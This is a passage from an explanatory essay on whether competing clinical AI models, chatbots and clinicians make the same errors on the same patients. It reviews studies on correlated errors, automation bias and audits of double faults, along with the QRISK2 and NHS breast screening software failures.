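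They then looked for what made some pairs of models more alike in their errors than others. Two models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture, which they could identify only for the HuggingFace models, added 7.6 points. They estimated that, after allowing for a shared developer, agreement was about 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

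A health service that buys the best product from each of two vendors may therefore get a pair whose mistakes are unusually alike. The pair may still be a good purchase, because accurate models make fewer mistakes. In a job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, employers did best with the newest model from each company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random.

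In the same simulation, all the employers were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. With 20 employers using 20 different models, about 20% got none. Independent random choices would have left out only 0.3%. Using different models was therefore far better than using one for people who could apply everywhere, but the models' decisions were still far from independent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

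Models from different vendors can make nearly identical errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Whether difficulty explains the overlap

Question difficulty explained much of the excess agreement in the Helm answers that Jo and colleagues reanalysed, and they found the same on HuggingFace. Their method comes from exam design, where it is called item response theory. It estimates the chance that model j gets question i right as

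Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into the probability of a correct answer. The researchers subtracted this probability from the model's actual score (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlated the differences. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can account for tempting wrong answers.

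This is close to the last calculation for tools A and B. In that example, however, doctors rated difficulty without seeing the tools' answers, while Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' results.

Adjusting for patient difficulty can explain away too much. Jo and colleagues proved that for any pattern of errors, some definition of difficulty makes the models look independent. With two triage tools, one such definition sorts patients into four types: those both tools get right, those only A gets wrong, those only B gets wrong, and those both get wrong. Within each type the tools' results never vary, so no correlation is left. This definition reclassifies the 42 patients whom both tools failed as "impossible" cases without changing anything about their care.

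Testing only similar models can also hide correlation, as happened with OpenAI's models. The researchers saw the same thing with 57 models trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers analysed only the forests, the models' errors looked uncorrelated. The correlation emerged only as they added 2 logistic regressions, 15 neural networks and finally 25 artificial models that succeeded or failed at random. In the triage example, a third tool that was right on 30 of the 42 double faults would suggest that A and B shared a blind spot.

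A regulator who compared only sepsis alarms trained on antibiotic orders could be reassured that their errors were independent, because the patients they all missed would simply look like difficult cases.

Jo and colleagues reached a firmer conclusion about an expanded HuggingFace dataset with 451 models. The models fell into two clusters that seemed to match developer and model family. The clusters did not match overall accuracy or skill in particular subjects, so they concluded that some monoculture existed in the dataset. They advised analysts to decide on theoretical grounds what a null model may account for, and to check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. For medical models, that means deciding whether gaps in shared training data count as "difficulty" or as part of what the test is meant to find.

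### When the hard patients are the same

Adjusting for case difficulty changes how many double faults count as excess, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the 42 people whom A and B both send to the wrong place.

The harm also falls unevenly. In the triage example, hard patients are a fifth of the total but account for 40 of the 42 double faults. A hard patient has a 20% chance of being misjudged by both tools, compared with 0.25% for an easy patient. If the hard group is mostly people who have several illnesses or who struggle to describe their symptoms in writing, both tools will regularly fail people who already have trouble getting care.

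But a case that is hard to diagnose from one kind of evidence may be easy to diagnose from another. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, paired 1,707 chest X-rays from a hospital in Ankara with CT scans of the same patients. Of 3,573 abnormalities on the CT scans, 45% were not visible on the X-ray, even to radiologists who had already seen the CT. Many were trivial, such as lung nodules smaller than 6 mm, but 109 were fractures. A second X-ray model would do little for those patients, but a CT scan, or a doctor pressing on the sore rib, might reveal the fracture.

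### Chatbots on medical cases

Difficulty could also explain much of why all seven AI systems tested by Sharma and colleagues failed the same 11 of 32 medical cases. They concluded that the failures looked like a product of shared training data, but their estimate of chance agreement ignores differences in difficulty between cases. If each system had a 55% chance of passing each case in the easiest quarter and a 10% chance of passing each of the others, otherwise independent systems would agree about 7.6 percentage points more often than that estimate predicts, which is the excess Sharma and colleagues found. All seven systems would be expected to fail the same 11 or 12 cases.

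Such a split would not by itself explain why most systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases. That finding is better evidence of shared tendencies. But the test may exaggerate how much the systems agree, because Sharma and colleagues took several of the wrong options from the systems' earlier mistakes on open-ended questions.

Individual systems were also inconsistent. On the six clinical problems that appeared in both question formats, the same system's verdict changed with the format in 38% of comparisons, while different systems disagreed with one another on only about 26% of cases overall. These figures cover different sets of cases, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some apparent diversity between vendors is the ordinary variability of a single chatbot. Sharma and colleagues recorded only one response per case, so they could not separate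 this variability from real differences between systems.

The results may not extend far beyond deliberately difficult cases like these. Nearly every case involved orthopaedics or radiology, and there was no comparison group of doctors.

A much larger test seems at first to show the opposite. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 language models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. They then compared the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. They reported correlations below 0.4 for every pair of models, with an average of 0.24, and concluded that the models were failing on different cases.

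The figures are Jaccard similarities rather than ordinary correlations. Each is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An average of 0.24 means that two lists of 100 had about 39 cases in common, since 39 / (200 − 39) is 0.24. Two random lists of that size from 2,756 cases would share about four. The models' worst failures overlapped roughly ten times as much as expected by chance, although any two lists still differed in most of their cases.

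Yan and colleagues wanted to know whether a common set of bad questions had caused the low scores. The limited overlap is a fair answer to that, but it is weak evidence that the models' errors are independent. The lists may also be partly arbitrary, because scores could not go below zero and the weaker models probably scored zero on more than 100 cases. Depending on how the researchers broke ties, this could have made the overlap look larger or smaller.

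### Five models for the same COVID-19 patients

Models that predict risk from hospital records also disagree on some patients and fail together on others. In *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026) trained five common types of model to predict which of 4,377 COVID-19 patients at five Brazilian hospitals would die, using 22 measurements from around the time of admission. The models performed almost identically overall, with AUCs of 0.85 or 0.86.

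Their predictions for individuals were less alike. In pairwise comparisons, one model's risk estimates accounted for 56% to 80% of the variation in the other's. The models also had different weaknesses. After the researchers retrained them on separate clusters of patients, TabPFN had an AUC of 0.75 among patients with low white blood cell counts, while the others scored close to 0.85. A hospital choosing a model by overall AUC would not have seen this difference.

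Many errors still fell on the same patients. All five models were right about 66.5% of the test patients and wrong about 11.5%. Between one and four models were wrong about each of the remaining 22%, so the average error rate was between 16% and 29%. Even at 29%, five models with independent errors would all have been wrong about only 0.2% of patients.

The models did diverge, as Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho emphasised, but their shared failures are at least as striking. Some of these are unavoidable. If a patient with a 20% risk of death dies, every model that estimated the risk correctly will have predicted survival. The five models also learned from the same patients and used the same measurements, which probably made their errors more alike than those of rival products would be. But even separately developed models may make similar errors, since according to *Monoculture Robust Learning*,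 ordinary training often produces little diversity unless developers aim for it.

### Commercial tools on the same scans

The evidence closest to a hospital's choice comes from studies that run competing products on the same patients. *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* (Jöbstl, Luger and colleagues, 2026) used CT scans from 740 patients in Innsbruck to compare three products on the European market: Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, contextflow's ADVANCE Chest CT and MeVis's Veolity. A radiologist reviewed the nodules the products marked and judged which needed further attention.

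By that standard the products looked nearly equal, finding 375, 341 and 373 nodules that needed attention. But 102 such nodules were missed by at least one product and found by another. Siemens's product missed 30 of these, contextflow's 69 and MeVis's 54. These misses total 153, so half of the 102 nodules must have been missed by one product and half by two. Depending on the product, between 41% and 57% of the missed nodules had at least a 10% estimated risk of being cancer.

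The products missed the same nodules more often than chance would predict, but a second product would still have helped. Of roughly 410 nodules, 51 escaped exactly two products, compared with about 16 if the misses had been independent. A hospital using contextflow's product could have found at least 39 of the 69 nodules that product missed by adding Siemens's, because Siemens's missed only 30 altogether. The hospital would also have had more false leads to deal with, since Siemens's product marked 965 findings that were harmless or were not nodules.

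Jöbstl and colleagues had no independent reader for the whole group, so nobody knows how many nodules all three products missed, which is the most important number for measuring a shared blind spot.

The products also differed in the growth rates they calculated for nodules. British guidelines allow doctors to stop monitoring a nodule if it takes more than 600 days to double in volume. By this rule, doctors could have stopped monitoring 17% of the nodules for which Siemens's product calculated a doubling time, 36% of those for MeVis's and 74% of those for contextflow's. Each percentage is based on only about 30 nodules, and the three sets were not identical. If the gap is real, using different products at different hospitals would give patients with similar nodules different follow-up, and at least one group would get the wrong advice.

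The Ankara study found larger differences between two chest X-ray products, which it called A and B. A detected fractures in 78% of the patients whose fractures were visible on the X-ray, and B in 23%. For visible nodules, the figures were 77% and 46%. B raised fewer false alarms about nodules, so some of that gap may come from where each vendor set its threshold.

Such figures limit the possible overlap but don't determine it. A hospital that used B and added A would catch fractures in at least another 55% of the affected patients, even if A found every fracture that B did. A hospital that already used A might gain nothing from adding B or might catch nearly all the fractures A missed, depending on whether A had also found the fractures that B found.

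One result suggests that the products differ in the kinds of images they read poorly, as well as in their thresholds. B detected 72% of visible pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on ordinary X-rays but only 45% on images from portable machines. A's rate barely changed, from 86% to 83%. Hospitals use portable machines mainly for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so a health system that relied on B alone would do worst for some of its sickest patients. Adding a second product or switching to A would address this weakness.

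### A test on ordinary patients

A more decisive study would run rival products, in the versions hospitals use, on every eligible patient over a set period and then track the patients' outcomes. The products should run in the background without affecting care, because prompt treatment after an alarm can prevent the predicted deterioration and make a correct alarm look false. The researchers would publish the number of patients each combination of products got wrong, which can't be calculated from each product's accuracy alone. They would also run each chatbot more than once and ask doctors to rate the difficulty of the cases without seeing any product's answers.

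Earlier comparisons excluded some patients before comparing the products. *Analysis and Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Algorithms* compared two eye-screening products at a Polish clinic using 60 patients with disease that needed referral and 110 without. The researchers first excluded about a quarter of patient visits because the images were not clear enough, so the study could not show whether the products failed on the same poor images. In Innsbruck, Jöbstl and colleagues left out 55 scans that at least one product had rejected. MeVis's product rejected 42 scans that the other two products accepted, so a second product would have been useful for these patients.

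Sometimes every algorithm excludes the same patients by design. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* tested several algorithms on women from two sites in the NHS breast screening programme. None could process mammograms of women with implants, or of women who needed more than the four standard images. The study had to exclude these women, who made up a fairly high proportion of the original data, so the algorithms look more dependable than they would be for everyone invited to screening.

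The accuracy of the reference answers is just as important. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade others overrates less accurate models that share its mistakes, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Biopsies, later scans and cancer registries take longer to provide answers but don't have this problem.

Breast screening is probably the best place to start, because programmes keep the images and can find out who later developed cancer. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, a 2020 study, tested algorithms on about 311,000 mammograms from the United States and Sweden. It mainly compared algorithms with radiologists, but a study of whether algorithms miss the same cancers could use data on the same scale. The recall and diagnosis rates it gives for American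 screening imply that about 4 women in 1,000 are found to have cancer, so roughly 230,000 mammograms would include 1,000 cancers. If two products each missed 10% of those, they would both miss about 10 if their errors were independent and 50 if half of each product's misses were shared. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large.

Hospitals cannot use these results because Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues could not disclose the names of their two vendors or the software versions. A hospital cannot tell whether it owns product B, or which product would find the fractures that B misses.

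## Whether clinicians catch a shared model's mistakes

Even if a whole country uses one model, thousands of separate clinicians may check its output before it affects patients. If they can spot and overrule its mistakes, the health system may already have the diversity it needs. Some American rules rely on this idea. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026), Medicare Advantage insurers can't refuse a hospital admission on the basis of an algorithm alone, and California requires a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is medically necessary.

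The argument holds only if clinicians are right about many of the patients the model gets wrong and keep judging for themselves after seeing its answer. A clinician also has to be involved before the harm happens, and one may not be when the NHS App sends someone straight to a pharmacy.

### Whether doctors and models fail on different patients

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written case vignettes, along with more than 40,000 answers from qualified physicians, from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

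Models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first.

Zöller and colleagues used these differences by combining physicians' and models' answers in a weighted vote. Adding a single physician improved every model's results, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

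These results show that doctors and models fail differently, but not that their errors are independent. The model with the fewest misses failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% of cases, and physicians failed in 49%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in about 17% of cases. But physicians also missed 70% of the diagnoses that this model missed, so both failed in about 24% of cases. Groups of five physicians did much better, naming 55% to 65% of the diagnoses a model missed, but most patients see one doctor at a time.

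The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so the mix was not typical of a clinic, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors for doctors to catch. The physicians answered without seeing any model's output, so the study didn't test how they would have responded to a wrong suggestion.

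Models that learn from human writing may pick up human errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a hint of this in forecasting. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors across five subject areas had much the same pattern as those of three language models (correlation 0.87). With only five areas, the similarity could be a coincidence.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women with breast cancer. Two radiologists had read each woman's previous mammogram as normal. Specialists re-examined these earlier images and judged that the radiologists had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of the women. One AI model failed to detect 17% of these missed cancers and 10% of the other cancers, while another failed to detect 20% and 13%. Both models also did worse on tumours whose location two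 specialists had marked differently.

Cancers that are hard for radiologists to detect are therefore somewhat harder for AI as well, but the overlap is far from complete. It is less clear how many of the missed cancers AI would have caught at the time. The better model also detected about 89% of the cancers that specialists could not see on the earlier mammograms even with hindsight, which suggests it was analyzing later images, on which the cancers were easier to see.

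### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested it on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

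After adjustment, the physicians who received flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first 18 points less often. These averages include the three vignettes with sound advice, so if the whole loss came from the three with flawed advice, it was about twice as large on those. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

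The comparison group received error-free advice, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. An American experiment can, because it also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) reported on clinicians who used vignettes to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the 457 participants were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

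Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The heatmap sometimes highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density, but this did little to help. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that accuracy with the biased model was 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

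Suppose a shared model raises clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points with most patients and lowers it by 11.3 points with one group. It would still raise average accuracy as long as that group made up less than about a fifth of patients. A health system that looked only at the average could conclude that its clinicians and the model were working well together.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

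In all of these studies, researchers supplied the bad advice deliberately, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. They rejected most of the errors, but a quarter is still a lot when the same software can repeat the mistake in every hospital.

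### When clinicians ignore good advice

Some studies have found the opposite problem, that clinicians give a model's advice too little weight. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% with access to a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about a study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they underweighted its advice, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect.

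Clinicians who ignore the model's advice keep their judgment independent, but they also lose most of the model's benefit. A health system needs clinicians who can tell good advice from bad, and the evidence that they can is weak. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for instance, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't.

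*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in ordinary care in which an algorithm could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers took this as strong evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look similar if the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, so finding out whether physicians catch its errors would require examining the cases it got wrong.

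### How one error becomes many

Deferring to a shared model can make each clinician more accurate but a second opinion less useful. Suppose the model is wrong about 5% of patients, and clinicians working alone are wrong about 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that all these errors are independent and that clinicians adopt the model's answer for half of their patients, chosen without regard to whether the model is right.

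1. When the model is wrong, a clinician is wrong in the 50% of cases where they follow it and in a tenth of the rest, or 55% in all.
2. When the model is right, a clinician is wrong only in a tenth of the cases they judge alone, or 5% in all.
3. Overall, a clinician is wrong about 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 5% = 7.5% of patients.
4. Two clinicians who use the model are both wrong about 0.05 × 0.55² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 1.75% of patients.

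The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| How often clinicians adopt the model's answer | One clinician wrong | Two clinicians both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 1.0% |
| 25% of the time | 8.75% | 1.1% |
| 50% of the time | 7.5% | 1.75% |
| 75% of the time | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| Always | 5% | 5.0% |

A hospital that tracked each clinician's accuracy would see steady improvement from the top row to the bottom. But a patient who saw two clinicians would be five times as likely to get a wrong answer from both in the bottom row as in the top. If 10,000 people nationwide had symptoms the model misjudges, clinicians working without the model would get about 1,000 of them wrong, while clinicians who followed it half the time would get 5,500 wrong, mostly in the same way.

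Different models would help if they failed on different patients. In the middle row, two clinicians whose models erred independently would both be wrong about only 0.56% of patients. Rival models often share errors, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

### Who should judge first

How independently clinicians judge a case depends partly on whether they see the model's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 American physicians to see a GPT-4 tool's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% on average, while those who saw it afterwards scored 75% on their own and 82% with its help. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant.

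Physicians who went first made their initial judgment without seeing the model's answer, but they then pasted their own answers into the tool along with the case, and this influenced its output. The researchers had instructed the model to do its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, however, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same vignette in only 3% of 29 cases. The sample was small, and Everett and colleagues decided on this analysis only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. Still, a physician who took the model's agreement as confirmation would often have been relying on a repetition of their own answers.

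The fix, in principle, is to have the clinician record a judgment before seeing the model's answer, and to have the model work from the patient's information without seeing that judgment. Neither answer is shared until both are complete. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel, and that a second, independent clinician settle disagreements. The clinician can still defer to the model after seeing its answer, but the hospital can use the recorded judgment to count how often a right answer turned into a wrong one.

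This protection may have a drawback. In the trial, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect care, than those who judged first. They were also about a minute faster per case, though that difference could be due to chance. When the model is usually right, making clinicians think first can delay good advice or reduce its effect. Among physicians who judged first, seeing the model's answer improved the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

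Researchers have not identified one best way for clinicians and AI to work together. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis of 52 studies, which found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. Teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than researchers had expected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone.

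Warnings can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six vignettes with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw a traffic-light rating of each recommendation and ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The rating was based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher.

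This is a promising way to use several models without asking a clinician to read several sets of advice. But the other models were not particularly likely to share an error that researchers had planted. They would be more likely to share one that ChatGPT made by itself, and might then give it a green light.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians can catch a model's errors only while they can still do the work themselves. The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

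Evidence from other fields is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* found that warnings about trainees accepting a model's output too readily came largely from opinion pieces and surveys. Even so, Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals were adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment.

In the earlier example, deferring to the model does more harm than a moderate loss of skill while the model is running. If clinicians' own error rate rose from 10% to 15%, those who followed the model half the time would be wrong about 57.5% of the patients it misjudged, up from 55%. The loss of skill would matter more if the health system had to switch the model off, because clinicians everywhere would then make 50% more errors than before they had it.

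### An audit of shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose an audit of double faults that would also show a hospital how many of a model's errors its clinicians could catch. Their invented example of 1,000 cases gives these counts.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

Clinicians judging alone are right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong, or 80%, even though the 15 cases that both get wrong are about twice as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. If clinicians adopted the model's answer half the time, they would be right in only 30 of the 75. An audit in which clinicians work without the model therefore measures the best they could do at catching its errors, and Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

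The proposed limit of 1.2 times the expected number of double faults comes to 0.86% of cases here. A hospital can be confident that the true rate is below this limit only if the whole margin of error is below it, so even a pair whose errors are independent will often fail by chance. In an audit of 1,000 cases, such a pair would produce about seven double faults on average but could pass with no more than two, which gives it a 3% chance of passing. With 20,000 cases, it would produce about 143 on average and could pass with up to 145, which raises the chance to 60%. A 90% chance of passing would take roughly 40,000 cases.

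Small audits are somewhat better at detecting a bad pair. In the example, the margin of error runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, so the pair clearly fails. If its true double-fault rate were 1.5%, only about half of 1,000-case audits would give such a clear result. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals with an unclear result to judge more cases or to use the model only for some kinds of patient. They also want a separate, stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm, which are rarer still.

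A limit tied to independence may also be the wrong test. Some patients are hard for everyone, so few pairs are likely to pass however large the audit. The best model in Zöller and colleagues' study would have failed because it had about 1.4 times as many double faults as independence predicts. Even so, physicians and models improved each other's results. A hospital might learn more from the share of the model's errors that its clinicians catch, which is easier to estimate and more directly relevant to patients.

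### A study in ordinary care

As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such a table for a hospital's own patients. Even a good table wouldn't show how clinicians behave after working with a model for a year. A field study could find out by randomly assigning clinics that share a model to three groups. Clinicians in the first group would not see the model's answer, those in the second would see it from the start, and those in the third would see it only after recording their own judgment. The model would run in all three groups so that researchers knew which patients it had misjudged in each.

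Experts who didn't know which group a patient was in would work out the right answer from later tests and outcomes. The main result would be the share of the model's own errors, not planted ones, that clinicians corrected before the errors affected care. Researchers would also check whether clinicians at different clinics made the same mistake about similar patients. Every few months, clinicians would judge some cases without the model so that researchers could see whether their skills had declined.

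Such a study could be much smaller than an audit that tries to prove independence. To distinguish clinicians who correct 80% of a model's errors from clinicians who correct 60%, researchers would need about 80 model errors in each group. If the model errs on 7.5% of patients, each group would need about 1,050 patients, or somewhat more because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. For dangerous errors that affect one patient in 1,000, each group would need about 80,000 patients.

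## Whether a shared fault is found and repaired sooner

When clinicians miss a model's mistake, the model goes on making it until someone notices the pattern and corrects the fault. People who favour a shared model expect faults to be found and repaired sooner than with many models, because every hospital's results are evidence about the same product and the vendor can write one repair for everyone. Their opponents reply that a fault present everywhere looks normal, because no hospital stands out and no patient gets a conflicting result from another hospital's tool.

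### How harm builds up before detection

The number of patients a fault affects is roughly

patients per month × rate of wrong outputs × share acted on × months undetected.

Suppose a national triage tool assesses a million patients a month, a fault gives 1 in 1,000 of them a wrong answer, and patients or staff act on half of those answers. The fault then affects 500 patients a month, or 6,000 if it takes a year to find. After discovery, the total keeps growing until someone repairs the tool or switches it off.

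Suppose ten vendors divide the same patients equally, and each product has its own, equally common fault. Each fault affects 50 patients a month, so the total is still 500. Splitting the market changes the expected harm only if it changes how common faults are or how long they last.

How long a fault lasts depends on how people find it. A yearly audit of every product would take the same time to find a fault in either arrangement. If detection depends on incident reports, the shared tool has a large advantage. Suppose staff recognise 1 in 100 of the wrong answers that people act on and report a tenth of those, and an investigator needs five similar reports to see a pattern. Staff using the shared tool would file a report every two months, so the investigator would find the fault after ten months, when it had affected 5,000 patients. Staff using each of the ten separate products would file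 a report every 20 months, so each fault would last 100 months and the ten together would affect 50,000 patients. Separate products have the advantage if people find faults by noticing conflicting answers, because two hospitals with different products might spot a conflict in the first month.

Pooled statistics can reveal a shared fault sooner than reports can. Suppose a bad update raises the share of patients with a missed serious illness from 1% to 1.2%. A hospital with 2,000 patients a month would see about 24 such cases instead of 20, and the excess would take about 11 months to reach three standard deviations. A hundred such hospitals would together see 2,400 cases instead of 2,000 in a single month, an excess of about nine standard deviations. But this works only if the analysts have figures from before the fault began. If the model had the fault from the start, the rate has been 1.2%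 for as long as the model has been in use, so its figures show no increase.

### A heart-risk calculator with a seven-year fault

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and English GPs used it to help decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The company ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a records system for GPs. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before integration. Errors in translating QRISK2's codes into the different set used by SystmOne then made the problem worse. As a result, the calculator could miscalculate a patient's risk when it took its data automatically from the medical record.

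In *Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, David Geddes, NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, told GPs that TPP had identified the translation errors in April 2016 and that any score since 2009 might be inaccurate. He did not say what had led TPP to look. Pulse reported that 2,500 practices used SystmOne, and *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (Management in Practice, 2016) gave a regulator's estimate that 35% of practices could have been affected. TPP's own count was 260,000 to 270,000 patients, averaging about 100 for each of the 2,500 practices. Spread evenly over seven years, that is little more than one patient per practice per month.

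Even a GP who followed those patients closely would have struggled to notice the errors. Most were small, and they mattered mainly when they moved a patient across a treatment threshold. Guidelines recommended offering statins above a ten-year risk of 10% if lifestyle changes hadn't worked. Among 100 patients whose true risk was 12% but whose score was 8%, about 12 would have a heart attack or stroke over ten years instead of the predicted eight. Four extra cases spread over a decade are too few for one practice to notice.

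The fault was in the integration with SystmOne, not in QRISK2 itself. The online version gave correct results, and so did the built-in calculator if a GP cleared it and typed in the patient's details by hand. Anyone who had done this for a few hundred patients and compared the scores could have found the fault years earlier. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016) reported that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, told GPs to use the website while TPP investigated. The website would not have worked as a fallback if the error had been in QRISK2's own formula, because it would have repeated the error.

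TPP repaired the software quickly once it knew about the fault. It disabled the calculator in May, and MHRA (2016) confirmed on 9 June that the problem was fixed. One repair covered every practice within about two months of the discovery, much as supporters of sharing would expect.

Correcting patients' care took more work. Each practice had to review a list of patients, starting with those not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. The NHS also had to trace patients who had moved to practices with other records systems. Recalculation could not fully undo the error, because the new scores used current records, so a higher score might only mean that the patient had grown older. For patients already on statins, the drugs had changed the cholesterol readings used in the score. The advice sent with Geddes's letter was to tell these patients that their correct untreated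 score was unknown.

TPP and the regulator thought few patients had come to harm. TPP expected that only a "handful" in each practice would need an appointment. They may be right, but they based their assessment on how far the scores moved, not on a count of heart attacks and strokes.

### An algorithm failure that was mostly something else

In May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer algorithm had failed and that an estimated 450,000 women in England had missed their final invitation to breast screening since 2009. Seven months later, the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that no such large-scale failure had occurred.

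Since the late 1980s the programme had invited women every three years according to their year of birth, so a woman's last screening could fall at any age from 67 to 70. A new specification, written in November 2013, required invitations to continue until a woman reached 71. Nobody changed the software or told the screening units to work differently, and it seems nobody responsible for the programme noticed the conflict. Most of the 450,000 women had received every invitation the programme was designed to send. Officials had also applied the 2013 wording to women whose screening was due before the wording existed.

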